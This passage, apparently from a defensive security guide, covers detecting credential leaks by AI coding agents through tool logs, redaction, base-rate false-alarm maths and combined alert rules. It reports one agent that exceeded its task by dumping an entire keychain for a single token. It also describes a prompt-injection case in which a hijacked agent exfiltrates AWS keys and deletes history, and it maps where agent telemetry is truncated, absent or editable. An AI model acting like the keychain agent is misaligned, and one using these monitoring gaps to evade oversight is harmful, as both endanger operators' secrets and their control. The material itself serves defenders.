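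Encoding can hide a key from every pattern, often unintentionally. Some software stores its settings in Base64, and a script that prints those settings prints any secret in them without a recognisable prefix or field name. The rule can decode text that is clearly Base64 and search the result, with a size limit to reduce processing. It can't search encrypted text unless the scanner has the decryption key.

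Logs can also split a key across records. Soto notes that streamed model replies can arrive in many small pieces, which a rule has to join before searching. Interpreter output may have the same problem if the agent's software logs it in parts. An agent influenced by an attacker could also leak a secret gradually. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) warns that detectors that check each output separately can miss encoded text and leaks spread over several turns.

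### How far to widen the pattern

The best test of a wider pattern is the precision of the alerts it adds. In the earlier invented example, four of the 2,000 runs that a company's agents completed in a week printed credentials. Suppose the prefix patterns find three of the four leaks and raise two false alarms, for 60% precision and 75% recall. The company then adds a pattern for any 40-character string. This finds the fourth leak but also matches hashes in 200 other runs, so only one of the 201 new alerts is correct. Recall rises to 100%, while overall precision falls to 4 in 206, or about 2%.

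If the fourth script printed its secret with a label, a pattern that matches the field name would find the same leak with far fewer false alarms. Defenders should therefore add patterns for specific field names before patterns based only on length or randomness.

A wide pattern can still be useful without raising an alert. By default, Splunk's rule records a match as a risk event with a score of 20 instead of sending it directly to an analyst, so that other evidence about the same system can raise its priority. But the rule gives a private key the same score as the word `password` followed by any six characters. It would be better to divide the patterns by how much each match proves:

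| Match in interpreter output | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| An AWS identifier with its secret, or a private-key header followed by the key itself | High alert |
| A complete token with a known prefix, such as a GitHub or Bedrock key | High alert |
| A value after a name such as `password`, excluding known placeholders | Medium alert |
| An AWS identifier alone | Low alert, or none for agents that read audit logs |
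| A long or random string with no name or prefix | No alert, but keep the match as supporting evidence |

An operator with enough labelled output could train a classifier like Rahman and colleagues' to review the last group. Their model takes about 10 milliseconds per prediction and can run on the operator's own machines, so they wouldn't have to send possible secrets to another provider. If half of the matches it accepted were real, as in the repository test, it would be precise enough to raise alerts.

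## What tool records miss when content is left out or cut short

The detection rules for internal addresses and printed keys search the script the model wrote or the output it received. They work on the agent's own records only if those records contain that text in full. The table below shows whether a tool log is enough. Each row adds to the records in the rows above it.

| Records kept | Did the agent contact an internal address? | Did it print a credential? | Did anyone use the credential later? |
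| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name and size only | No. The log shows that code ran but gives no destination. | No. A size doesn't identify the text. | No. Nothing identifies the credential. |
| Arguments added | Partly. The script may name the address, but that doesn't prove a connection, and a library call may name nothing. | Partly. The script may contain a print statement, but not the text it printed. | Partly. A later tool call may contain the key, if the same agent used it. |
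| Output added | Partly. A reply from an internal service is strong evidence, but a script can connect and print nothing. | Yes, if the log holds the whole output in readable form. | Partly. An analyst can search later tool calls for the exact key, but use elsewhere leaves no tool record. |
| Host, network and cloud audit records added | Yes, if a host sensor was running on the machine. | Yes, from the stored output. The added records rarely contain printed text. | Partly. The cloud audit log can show calls to the services it covers, but not a login to a company database. |

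A tool log with complete output is enough to detect a printed credential, but not to answer the other two questions. Even with the fullest set of records, the last one can be answered only in part because, as detection.fyi notes, CloudTrail records the use of stolen role credentials under the role's own identity.

The table also assumes that every record is complete. Even with every content setting turned on, an operator may have only a name and a size for some calls.

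### Claude Code's limits on arguments and output

When `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` is set, Claude Code adds a tool call's arguments to its `tool_result` event in a `tool_input` field. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code truncates any single value over 512 characters and limits the whole field to about 4,000 characters. Eight values of 512 characters would fill the field, so a call with more long values could lose some of them entirely.

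Anthropic says Cowork has the same limits. A long script would therefore lose most of its text in this field, although Niemi describes Cowork's export as including full detail.

Elastic's *Claude Code*, which documents a connector for these logs, lists `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` as a setting that adds tool output to the events. But according to Anthropic's documentation, that output appears only on trace spans.

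A test in *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) supports Anthropic's version. Holmwood recorded Claude Code on Windows using a network proxy, Claude Code's own telemetry and the operating system's process events. He had turned that setting on, but the `tool_result` event he published gives the output's size, not its text. An operator who relied on Elastic's table could wrongly believe they were storing output.

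Leaving a setting off by mistake would be easy to miss, because the event lacks the matching fields and Elastic's connector accepts it without an error.

### An address at character 900

Suppose the model writes a 1,400-character script for the cost report. The script begins with a long list of team names, and the metadata address starts at character 900. If Claude Code keeps only the first 512 characters of the script in `tool_input`, that field won't include the address. Whether another field in the event log includes it depends on how the agent runs the script.

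| How the agent runs the script | What the other event fields contain | Would a rule find the address? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a Bash command | `full_command` contains the whole script | Yes, if the rule searches `full_command` |
| Through a code interpreter connected by MCP | The names of the server and the tool | No |
| As a file that the agent saves with the Write tool and then runs from Bash | `full_command` contains only the command that runs the file | No |
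| Through the PowerShell tool | Anthropic lists no equivalent of `full_command` | Probably not |

Claude Code doesn't truncate `full_command`, so the rule for Bash commands should search that field instead of `tool_input`. Elastic's connector copies `full_command` into `process.command_line`, which host sensors also use. An analyst should therefore check whether a value there came from Claude Code or a host sensor before treating it as independent evidence.

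For the other three cases, the raw API bodies are the best fallback, because the body of the model's response contains the tool call with its arguments. When Claude Code puts a body directly in a log event, it truncates the body at 60 KB by default, but a single response is rarely that long.

A more detailed form of beta tracing can also include the full arguments in a trace. An organisation needs Anthropic's approval to use it in interactive terminal sessions. The fields aren't part of the stable format, so a detection rule that depends on them could break after an update.

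A rule can detect missing text by comparing the length of the logged arguments with `tool_input_size_bytes`, a field in the `tool_result` event that gives the size of the complete arguments. In Holmwood's published record, both are 128, so nothing was lost. For the 1,400-character script, the size field would give more than 1,400, while the logged text would be only a little over 512 characters. The rule could then mark the call as incompletely searched instead of clean. Some characters take more than one byte, so the comparison needs a margin for text that isn't in plain English.

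### Output that leaves no trace event

The `tool.output` trace event holds output text, and each value in it has a default limit of 60 KB. If Claude Code truncates a value, it adds a flag and the original length, so a rule can find the affected calls.

An operator can raise the limit with `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_CONTENT_MAX_LENGTH`. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the default suits systems that accept at most 64 KB in one field. Raising the limit helps only if the SIEM accepts larger values. Otherwise, the SIEM may still cut the text, without adding a flag to show it did.

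Claude Code writes a `tool.output` event only when a call returns successfully, so failed calls produce none. For example, the script in the cost report could print the credentials and then crash while opening the billing bucket. Claude Code's error types include `ShellError`, so the crash would probably count as an error and the event would be missing. The full error message might repeat some of the printed text, but Anthropic doesn't specify how much.

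The event covers Bash, MCP tools and several tools that read files or web pages, but Anthropic's list doesn't include PowerShell. That could leave a large gap on Windows, where Holmwood found that Claude Code ran his commands through PowerShell. For MCP tools, the event also requires version 2.1.283 or later, so a company whose developers update at different times may store an interpreter's output on one laptop and not on another. The `service.version` field shows which version sent each record, except in desktop app sessions, where it gives the app's version.

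The model normally still receives the output of a failed call or a PowerShell command, so the text should appear in the next raw API request. But a request contains the whole conversation, so it is much more likely than a response to exceed the 60 KB limit. At roughly four characters per token, that limit is about 15,000 tokens, which a coding agent can exceed after reading a few files.

Claude Code can instead save complete bodies as files and put only a file path in the event. This avoids the limit, but the files stay on the developer's machine until a log collector copies them.

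### Sessions that the settings don't reach

Administrators can use managed settings to fix where Claude Code sends its telemetry. According to Anthropic, this doesn't ensure that Claude Code sends any, because separate variables turn on logs, metrics and traces. If the managed settings omit those variables, a developer can turn off any of these signals. So can the settings file in a repository the developer opens, unless the developer's own environment already sets the variable. Elastic makes the broader claim that fixing the destination prevents anyone from silently redirecting or disabling telemetry on managed devices. Given Anthropic's account, administrators should also set `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` and `OTEL_TRACES_EXPORTER` in managed settings.

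Claude Code also runs in places where a laptop's settings don't apply:

| Session | Where the administrator configures telemetry |
| --- | --- |
| Terminal, or the Code tab of the desktop app | Managed settings |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Managed settings delivered from a server, or the variables of the cloud environment |
| Claude in a shared Slack channel | The variables of the cloud environment only |
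| Cowork | The admin console |

A company that distributes settings only to its devices would get no telemetry from its cloud sessions, because Anthropic doesn't apply device settings in the environments it hosts. Remote Cowork sessions also run on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic says Claude Code has no device policy to read there.

Cloud sessions send telemetry through their own restricted network, so the administrator may also have to add the log collector to the list of permitted sites.

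A detection rule can miss records even when they arrive. Sessions from the desktop app's Code tab use the service name `claude-code-desktop`, so a rule that filters on `claude-code` alone misses them. The desktop app's workspace Bash tool also omits the field that shows whether the agent asked to run outside the sandbox. A rule that requires that field would never match the tool's calls.

The SIEM can't raise an alert about a session that sends it no events. An operator can look for missing sessions by comparing those in the SIEM with another source, such as host records that show when Claude Code started. A machine that runs Claude Code but sends no events needs attention, whether the cause is a broken setting or a deliberate change.

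### Cloud logs that are off by default

AWS's *AgentCore generated built-in tools observability data* describes built-in metrics for the code interpreter's calls, errors and response times. An operator has to turn on observability for the interpreter to get a record of each call.

The span for `InvokeCodeInterpreter` records the session, the time taken and any error type, but not the code or its output. The application log has fields for the request and the response. In a sample from Sumo Logic, a log-analysis company, the request contains a one-line program and the response contains the text it printed. A rule that searches for the metadata address or a printed key would therefore need the application log.

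CloudTrail doesn't fill this gap, because it redacts the contents of requests and responses in AgentCore Gateway, the service that connects agents to tools. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* describes this redaction. CloudTrail logs Gateway requests as data events, which record operations on or inside a resource and are separate from changes to the account's resources. AWS states that CloudTrail never shows data events on its Event history page and doesn't log them by default, so the operator has to turn them on and pay extra.

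Running code in an interpreter is also an operation on a resource, so the same default probably applies, but the redaction may work differently. Operators can easily check both by running a harmless script with a distinctive comment, then searching the trail for the call and the comment.

Reading a file from S3 is a data event too. In the cost report example, a thief who used the printed key only to download the billing files might leave no entry in the cloud audit log unless the operator had turned on data events for that bucket. Without those events, the lack of later entries for the key would not prove that nobody had used it.

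Amazon Bedrock's log of model requests and responses, which can contain both code and output, is also off by default. Without such a log, the Splunk rule for sensitive data in prompts has nothing to search.

### Child processes

A tool call often starts a program that starts others. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to these programs, so even those that can report their own activity won't unless someone configures them separately. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to programs started from Bash or PowerShell. A program that supports tracing can use this identifier to attach its records to the right tool call, but most scripts and command-line tools don't do this.

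Holmwood found that the agent software also starts programs on its own. In one run, the operating system recorded 27 program launches that matched nothing in the agent's telemetry or its traffic with the model. One was a calculator that he had triggered as part of the test. Claude Code itself had started the other 26 for tasks such as running Git commands, listing running programs and querying the Windows registry.

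These launches were routine, and they show that a tool log doesn't cover everything an agent product does on a machine. A launch with no matching tool call therefore isn't good evidence of an attack, and a rule that treated it as one would have raised 26 false alarms in a single run.

Matching tool records to process events is also hard. Process events don't contain a tool-call identifier, so Holmwood put a unique marker in each command. Ordinary runs have no such marker, so an analyst has to rely on times, command text and the process tree. Even a session with one tool call produced about 900 process events.

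### Records that an attacker can change

Claude Code and the commands it executes run under the developer's account. Those commands may therefore be able to change the records Claude Code saves locally about them, including complete API bodies and session transcripts. Holmwood, who assumed an attacker with full access to the machine, produced several runs in which the agent's telemetry conflicted with the process events.

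Sending records to another system quickly gives an attacker less time to alter them, and Claude Code exports events every five seconds by default. This protects only the records already sent, because an attacker who controls the agent's software can still influence what it reports next.

The collector also needs protection against false records. Anyone who uses a Claude cloud environment can read its variables, and Anthropic warns administrators not to store a collector's access token there. Someone with that token might be able to send fake events. The agent's execution role also shouldn't have permission to change or delete stored logs.

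Claude Code numbers its events from zero each time it starts. Anthropic provides the numbers for ordering events, but a gap can also show that some never arrived, perhaps because of a network fault. An unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an attacker who controls the software could avoid leaving a gap.

If the SIEM received only names and sizes, investigators may still find the content in the local transcript and its companion files. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, so responders should copy them soon after an alert. They should also consider that someone could have altered the files.

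### What names, sizes and sequences can suggest

A tool log without content still records the time, duration, size and outcome of each call. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists a few more fields that tracing can record without content, including the approximate length of the result in tokens and a broad category for the first program in a Bash command, such as version control or package management.

Output sizes are better for ruling out a leak than for confirming one. An output of fewer than 60 bytes is too short to contain both an AWS key identifier and its secret in plain form, and an output of zero bytes contains no secret. But the script may have saved its results to a file, which a later call could read. In Holmwood's record, the command wrote a file and the output size was zero.

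Confirming a leak from its size is much harder, because ordinary output can be any size. Suppose each run makes five tool calls at the company whose agents complete 2,000 runs in a week. Four of the 10,000 calls print credentials, with outputs of between 1,000 and 2,000 bytes. If 3% of the other calls have outputs in the same range, a rule based on size alone would raise 304 alerts to find the four leaks, a precision of 1.3%.

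Checking the order of calls can reduce the number of false matches. In the cost report, a failed attempt to open the bucket may come just before the script that prints the credentials. Suppose the rule also requires a failed call immediately before the match. If this leaves 15 of the 300 false matches and two of the four leaks, precision rises to about 12%, but recall falls to 50%. Agents also normally fix mistakes by running a short script after a failure and trying again, so the sequence fits innocent work just as well.

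Unusual tools are a slightly better clue. If an agent that has only read documents starts running shell commands, its operator should find out why. But with details turned off, Claude Code logs every tool on a user-configured MCP server as `mcp_tool`, so a new code interpreter would look the same as a calendar tool the agent had used for months. Changes in permission mode are also useful. Claude Code logs them even when no content settings are turned on, so an analyst can look for code that ran after an agent stopped asking for approval.

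All these clues describe the overall pattern of a run, which a script that fetches credentials doesn't change in any distinctive way. An attacker's instructions could also produce a run of ordinary length. A log without content is most reliable for locating evidence elsewhere. It gives the time and session of each tool call, so an analyst can search the host, network and cloud records for the same few seconds. Without those records, the analyst can tell from the log that the agent ran code but not what the code did.

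## Whether to store full interpreter output

Storing interpreter output lets a detection rule find a printed key, but it also copies the key into the log. Keeping complete records and limiting copies of secrets are both reasonable goals, and scanning the output before storing it partly meets both.

### The case for storing it

Without interpreter output, a tool log may show nothing unusual when a credential leaks. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that follows instructions hidden in a GitHub issue. The agent reads the developer's AWS credentials file, sends the contents to an outside server and deletes the project's history, but the log shows only tool calls that look legitimate.

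Raising an alert doesn't require storing the text for long. Elastic's rule for credentials in prompts runs every ten minutes and searches the previous 30 minutes of logs, so it would still work if the operator deleted the text after an hour.

Storing output for longer helps with later searches and investigations. A defender who learns in October that a supplier's keys have a new prefix can search September's output for them. An investigator can read what each step returned to the model, which helps them find where a problem began. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of vulnerable code changes in which reviewers agreed least about the origin of a flaw when the records contained only the final file.

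### The case against storing it

Storing full interpreter output copies any secrets it contains into a system that many analysts can search. Elastic warns that credentials in prompts persist in the logs that its rule searches. It tells responders to replace the exposed secret and, where feasible, remove it from stored logs.

The danger of storing a secret depends on how long the secret works. The key in the cost report expires in under six hours, so a copy older than that is harmless, but a database password printed by the same agent might work for years.

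Output can also contain personal data, such as names in a payroll file. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), points out that when a company uses one agent system for many tasks, the model's logs can accumulate information about people from all of them. The risk grows if an outside company runs the model.

Storage costs matter mainly at scale. At an average of 20 KB of output per call, the company with 10,000 tool calls a week would add only 200 MB a week. A company with a million long runs a day could add terabytes.

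OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content out by default because of storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules. They suggest recording content directly on spans where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example in pre-production environments. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, they recommend storing content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span.

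### Hashes, labels and pointers

Shah and Kathrotia extend this idea with a design that creates a record whenever content moves between an agent's prompt, its memory and the outside world. Each record contains labels for the content's source and sensitivity, a hash (a short value calculated from the content) and a pointer to any full text in a separate store. It also contains the previous record's hash, so later changes to the log are detectable.

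In their test, these records averaged 524 bytes. They estimate that a million runs a day with a thousand records each would produce about half a terabyte daily. Storing 20 KB of text with each record would add about 20 terabytes a day.

However, their design still needs the content itself. A rule can't search a hash for a credential, so something has to scan the text before it is hashed. Shah and Kathrotia also keep the text that reviewers need, including tool arguments and transcripts, in an encrypted or access-controlled store. If any of that text enters the agent's long-term memory, they say the operator must keep the original for as long as the memory exists, which could conflict with a short deletion period.

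Their results don't settle the question for leaked credentials either. In a test with 120 faulty runs and 120 normal ones, checking the full records caught 98.3% of violations, compared with 16.7% for checking a log of tool calls alone. But the researchers introduced six types of fault, such as reused approvals and lost user instructions, and none involved a printed key.

### Scanning at the collector

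A collector is a program that receives telemetry, can change it and forwards it to storage. As Honeycomb's *Handle sensitive information* explains, a collector can redact data before it leaves the operator's environment. An operator could use one as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the complete interpreter output to the collector. This requires content logging, even if the operator plans to keep none of the text.
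2. The collector holds the output in memory and searches it for credential-like strings, using prefixes and field names.
3. For each match, it sends the SIEM an alert with the credential's type and the call identifier, but not the credential.
4. It replaces the match with the type and a keyed fingerprint, a code calculated from the credential and a separate secret key.
5. It forwards the redacted text to the SIEM. It then discards the original or sends it to a separate store that few people can read and that deletes it after a fixed period.

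The output from the cost report would then look like this in the SIEM, with invented fingerprints:

```
AccessKeyId: ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE,
SecretAccessKey: [aws-secret hmac:5b1e09c4a7d2],
Token: [aws-session-token hmac:c83f4e60119b],
Expiration: 2026-10-05T15:09:54Z
```

The key identifier stays readable because it is harmless alone and responders may need it to search the cloud audit log.

OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026) describes a collector component that can do part of this work. It replaces only the matching text, with asterisks or a hash. It can also record how many fields it masked, and a SIEM rule can raise an alert when that number appears on interpreter output. However, the processor doesn't label the type of match. If the operator also uses it to mask email addresses, the rule can't distinguish an address from a private key without another processing step.

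A scanner can also run earlier, inside the agent's own process. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for a hook, which is operator code that can change the text before a span records it. Many operators keep only a sample of their spans, and the conventions advise calling the hook even for spans that sampling will drop. A scanner in the hook could therefore check runs that never reach the collector, but an attacker who controlled the agent's software could disable it.

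Some copies of the output bypass the collector. Elastic's AgentCore rule reads logs that AWS has delivered to an S3 bucket, so any secrets reach the bucket before the operator can scan the logs. That bucket needs the same access limits and deletion period as the store for original text. Claude Code also keeps an unredacted copy in its local transcripts.

### Why the fingerprint needs a key

A hash function always gives the same result for the same input, and calculating the input from the result is impractical. But anyone who sees a plain hash can hash likely secrets and look for a match.

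An attacker can recover a short secret from its hash by trying every possible value. At an assumed billion guesses a second, trying every six-digit code takes a thousandth of a second, and trying every password of eight lowercase letters, about 209 billion possibilities, takes roughly three and a half minutes. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns that hashes of user identifiers are also reversible in practice if the possible values are few and predictable.

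A random 40-character AWS secret has far too many possible values for this attack to work. But a scanner that uses field names will also match passwords that people chose, so the collector should use a keyed fingerprint for every match.

The usual method is a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC), which combines the secret with a key that only the collector holds:

fingerprint = HMAC(key, secret)

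Someone who reads the log without the key can't test guesses. The same value always produces the same fingerprint, so, as Grafana's *otelcol.processor.redaction* notes, analysts can match records by a value without seeing it. Suppose the finance agent prints a database password on Monday, and the same fingerprint appears in a customer support agent's output on Thursday. The analyst knows that both agents had the same password and can look for how it spread. If a supplier reports a leaked credential, someone with the fingerprint key can calculate its fingerprint and search the old logs for it.

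The comparison works only if every collector uses the same key and hashes exactly the same text. Grafana's component hashes everything the pattern matched, and its pattern language can't require a label without including it in the match. A secret printed once after `SecretAccessKey` and once after `aws_secret_access_key` would therefore get two different fingerprints. To avoid this, the operator has to separate the value from its label before hashing. Changing the key also prevents matches with older fingerprints, unless the operator keeps the old key for searches.

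The sample configurations from OpenTelemetry and Grafana load the key from an environment variable. An agent on the same machine might be able to read the key, so the collector should run somewhere the agent's code can't access.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, but their records also contain hashes of whole pieces of content. If a script prints only a short password, someone could recover it from a plain hash of the output by guessing, just as they could recover an identifier. Operators who adopt the design should use keyed hashes for content too.

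### Where the compromise fails

If the same patterns control both alerts and redaction, any secret they miss stays readable in the SIEM and triggers no alert. In the earlier invented example, the prefix patterns found three of four leaks, so one working credential would remain in the log. The operator can reduce this risk by using broader patterns for redaction than for alerts. A Git hash masked by mistake wastes much less of an analyst's time than a false alarm, and the fingerprint still shows where else the hash appeared.

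Storing redacted output lets the operator search it later with new patterns and find keys that the old ones missed, which is impossible if no output was stored. But once the original is gone, an investigator can't recover anything the scanner removed by mistake.

Redaction can also prevent the rule for internal addresses from matching. Both OpenTelemetry and Grafana publish sample patterns that mask every IPv4 address. An operator who copied one of these patterns would remove `169.254.169.254` from the logs before the SIEM could search for it. The redaction component has a list of values to leave unchanged, which should include internal and cloud platform addresses.

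Two of the component's defaults can also prevent a credential alert. It deletes every field that isn't on its allowed list before it searches the others, so if the operator forgets to list the output field, it deletes the printed key without an alert. It also searches only text values unless the operator changes a setting. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, tool results should be structured objects where the software supports them, so a printed key inside one could pass through unsearched.

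A broken scanner is hard to notice. OpenTelemetry's component omits any count that would be zero, so a missing masking count could mean that the output was clean, the pattern was wrong or the scanner never ran. A count of allowed fields shows that the scanner ran, but not that its patterns work. According to Grafana, its version of the component adds no counts by default, has no metrics of its own and reports itself as unhealthy only when its configuration is invalid. A valid pattern that matches the wrong text wouldn't change its reported health.

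The operator can monitor the scanner by having a script print a fake key every hour and raising an alert if the expected fingerprint doesn't arrive. They should also decide in advance what the collector does with output it can't scan. Sending it to the restricted store is safer than sending it to the SIEM, although it delays any alert until the scanner works again.

### Data-protection guidance

The AEPD guidance describes agent logs as a safeguard, because they make actions traceable and discourage abuse, but also as a possible form of excessive surveillance. It suggests collecting only the information essential for traceability and security, replacing users' identities with pseudonyms and setting expiry periods. An operator can follow this advice and still investigate alerts by giving a few responders access to the list that links pseudonyms to names.

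*Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, has no equivalent advice on agent logs, but its general rules are relevant when employees use an agent. It tells employers to define a purpose for monitoring, tell workers about it, limit access to the people who need it and follow a deletion schedule. Workers can usually request the personal information that monitoring collects about them, which may include their stored prompts.

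The same guidance tells employers not to keep information "just in case" they find a purpose for it later. This is a problem for defenders who want to store output for detection rules that nobody has written yet. They would probably have a stronger case if they defined the purpose in advance as finding leaked credentials, set a fixed retention period, and could show that new rules had found real leaks within that period. Using the same logs to judge employees' performance would need a separate justification.

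Employers who monitor work emails and messages, including for data security, must complete a data protection impact assessment, according to the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*. An operator should also complete one before storing prompts to an agent, because they are similar enough to work emails and messages.

### Which choice fits which agent

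How long to keep original text should depend on how long incidents take to discover. In the Hugging Face case, the alert that started OpenAI's response came six days after the intrusion ended, so a store that deleted text after three days would have had none left from the intrusion. When an alert fires, responders should copy the run's original text into the case file so that it isn't deleted during the investigation.

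| Choice | Conditions that favour it |
| --- | --- |
| Full output in the SIEM | The agent runs in a test environment with invented data, its credentials expire quickly and few people can search the logs. |
| Redacted output in the SIEM, with the original in a restricted store for a few weeks | The agent runs code in production and can obtain credentials, and the operator has staff to maintain the scanner. |
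| Redacted output only | The output often contains health, payroll or customer data, and host and cloud records are good enough to support an investigation. |
| No output | The sandbox has no network access, execution role or stored passwords, or the operator can't protect any store that would hold the text. |

The finance agent in the cost report fits the second row. It can obtain credentials, and an investigator would need the original text of the billing file to look for a planted instruction. The company would have a stronger reason to discard the original text if it also gave the agent access to payroll records.

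## False alarms, combined signals and testing

Once the rules are running, analysts have to decide whether to respond to every alert or only to combinations of alerts. The choice is hard because agents routinely take many actions that security teams have long treated as signs of an intruder.

### Alerts that ordinary agents set off

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines, where the company's software blocks or records suspicious program behaviour. Credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits from AI agents and the programs they started. Execution, which means running code in ways attackers often do, made up 28.8%. Sophos counted unique machines instead of events, so one busy machine can't dominate the totals.

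Several agents that triggered credential rules seem to have been doing legitimate work. One rule, which detects programs that decrypt credentials saved in a browser, produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. Claude Code triggered it through GStack, a popular set of add-on skills whose browsing skill decrypts browser data to automate a session for the user. Sophos calls this case "almost certainly benign" but thinks the rule should still flag it. In another case, Claude Code closed a running browser, ran a Python script that read its credential store, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager.

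These figures are shares of hits, not false-alarm rates. Sophos didn't publish how many harmless actions raised no alert or how many hits were attacks, so the 56.2% figure for credential hits doesn't show how many were thefts. The data also come from a single vendor's customers (The Hacker News, 2026), and from rules on the host, not from searches of tool arguments or interpreter output.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) comes closer to measuring precision. Fishbein reviewed about 73,000 AI-related alerts from customers of the security company Intezer and classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. For the noisiest rules on agent activity, 77% to 99% of alerts were benign. Recall can't be calculated from these figures because the data doesn't include attacks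 that raised no alert.

The 5.8% matters most for leaked credentials. In one of these cases, an agent that needed a single token wrote every secret in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but the file briefly exposed all the secrets. If only alerts on attacks count as correct, precision across Fishbein's data is 0.02%, and if alerts on exposures count too, it is nearly 300 times higher. Operators need to choose a definition before they measure precision. For printed keys, the broader one makes more sense because the key needs replacing regardless of why the agent printed it.

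### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate rule raises mostly false alarms if harmful events are rare enough. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this result, known as the base-rate fallacy. It also cites one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

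Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, and 5 of them obtain a credential from an internal service and print it. A rule for internal addresses catches 90% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones:

- Correct alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alerts: 99,995 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Precision: 4.5 / 504.5 ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose an alert also requires a credential-like string in the output. This check catches 80% of the harmful calls and matches 1% of the harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, the numbers become:

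- Correct alerts: 4.5 × 0.80 = 3.6
- False alerts: 500 × 0.01 = 5
- Precision: 3.6 / 8.6 ≈ 42%

Analysts would have about nine alerts a day instead of 504, at the cost of a drop in recall from 90% to 72%.

The gain shrinks when one legitimate task triggers both signals. For example, a coding agent that tests a login page might connect to a database on the private network and print the test password. The gain therefore depends on the share of the address rule's false alarms that also contain a credential-like string, which may be far above the 1% measured across all harmless calls.

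| Share of the address rule's false alarms that also match the output check | False alerts a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent signals) | 5 | 42% |
| 5% | 25 | 13% |
| 20% | 100 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 250 | 1.4% |

An operator can estimate this share by counting how many of 200 false alarms from the address rule have a match in their output.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how false alarm rates vary with the kind of harmless work being checked. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if the rest were ordinary runs and 3.9% if they were hard negatives. A trial that leaves out an operator's most suspicious-looking legitimate work will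 therefore make a rule seem better than it is.

Combining signals also helped in a much larger test. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared eleven detection designs in a simulation of a big technology company. Signatures that each matched a single event found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A design that combined the signals about each identity, and gave less weight to rules that fired often, found 63% with 11 false alarms a day. These results are close to a best case, because the simulation logged every system and supplied every identifier needed to match the records. On a real set of login records, Canale's designs found almost nothing when limited to ten false alarms a day.

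### A rule that combines three signals

The rule below looks for internal access, then a credential-like string in the output of the same session, then the first use of that identity in a new place. It combines matches from the internal-address and interpreter-output rules with the cloud audit log.

```
# Run whenever one of the three records arrives,
# and compare the times of the events, not of their arrival

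for each leak in OUTPUT_MATCHES:

    # Internal access earlier in the session or in the same call
    access = INTERNAL_MATCHES where
        session_id = leak.session_id
        and time is between 30 minutes before the leak
            and 5 seconds after it

    # Later use of the credential
    use = CLOUD_AUDIT where
        (key_id = leak.key_id
            and time is between the leak and the key's expiry,
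                or 30 days if the key has no expiry)
        or (key_id is missing
            and identity = leak.execution_identity
            and time is within 6 hours after the leak)

    # Keep only use that is new for the identity
    new_use = use where the service or the source network
        does not appear for that identity
        in the 30 days before the leak

    # Set the priority
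    if access and new_use:    Urgent
    else if new_use:          High
    else:                     keep each rule's own severity
```

The five seconds allow for small differences between clocks. In the cost report, one call both contacts the metadata service and prints the key, and the host's clock may run slightly ahead of the agent application's.

The rule works only if the operator has stored which container and execution role belong to each session. In Canale's simulation, without the inventory that linked devices to their owners, the evidence about one person was split between two identities and false alarms rose by 64%.

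The time windows are starting points. An exact match on a key identifier is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it can have a long window. A match on the role alone needs a short window, because the agent uses the same role all day. In Canale's simulation, the weight of each signal faded over time, and increasing the half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

Comparing each use with the 30 days before the leak also means that a thief's second call to an unfamiliar service still counts as new, whereas Elastic's execution-role rule would treat the service as familiar by then. However, a newly created agent has no history, so all its calls count as new at first.

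The combined rule never reaches Urgent in these cases:

- A thief uses the key only for services and networks that the role already uses.
- The credential is a database password or another company's key, so the cloud audit log doesn't record its use. Adding database and sign-in logs would cover some of these.
- The credential leaks from a local file or an environment variable, without an internal connection, as in the first theft at Hugging Face.
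- The script saves or sends the credential without printing it, or the log has lost that part of the output.
- One agent fetches the credential and a subagent prints it in a separate session. Joining on the prompt identifier can fix this if both sessions have it.

Timing is a bigger problem than any of these, because the rule can't return Urgent until someone has used the credential, and by then the theft has succeeded. The rule is useful for deciding which alerts to read first, but it shouldn't replace the alerts it is built from.

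### Alerts that deserve a response alone

Elastic, in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion, prefers alerts on single outcomes because sequences are easier to evade. It names four outcomes that should raise an alert even when an approved agent started the program:

- a server process starts an unexpected shell or downloader
- a program collects credentials
- someone uses those credentials
- a new program, or one linked to an agent, contacts an unusual destination

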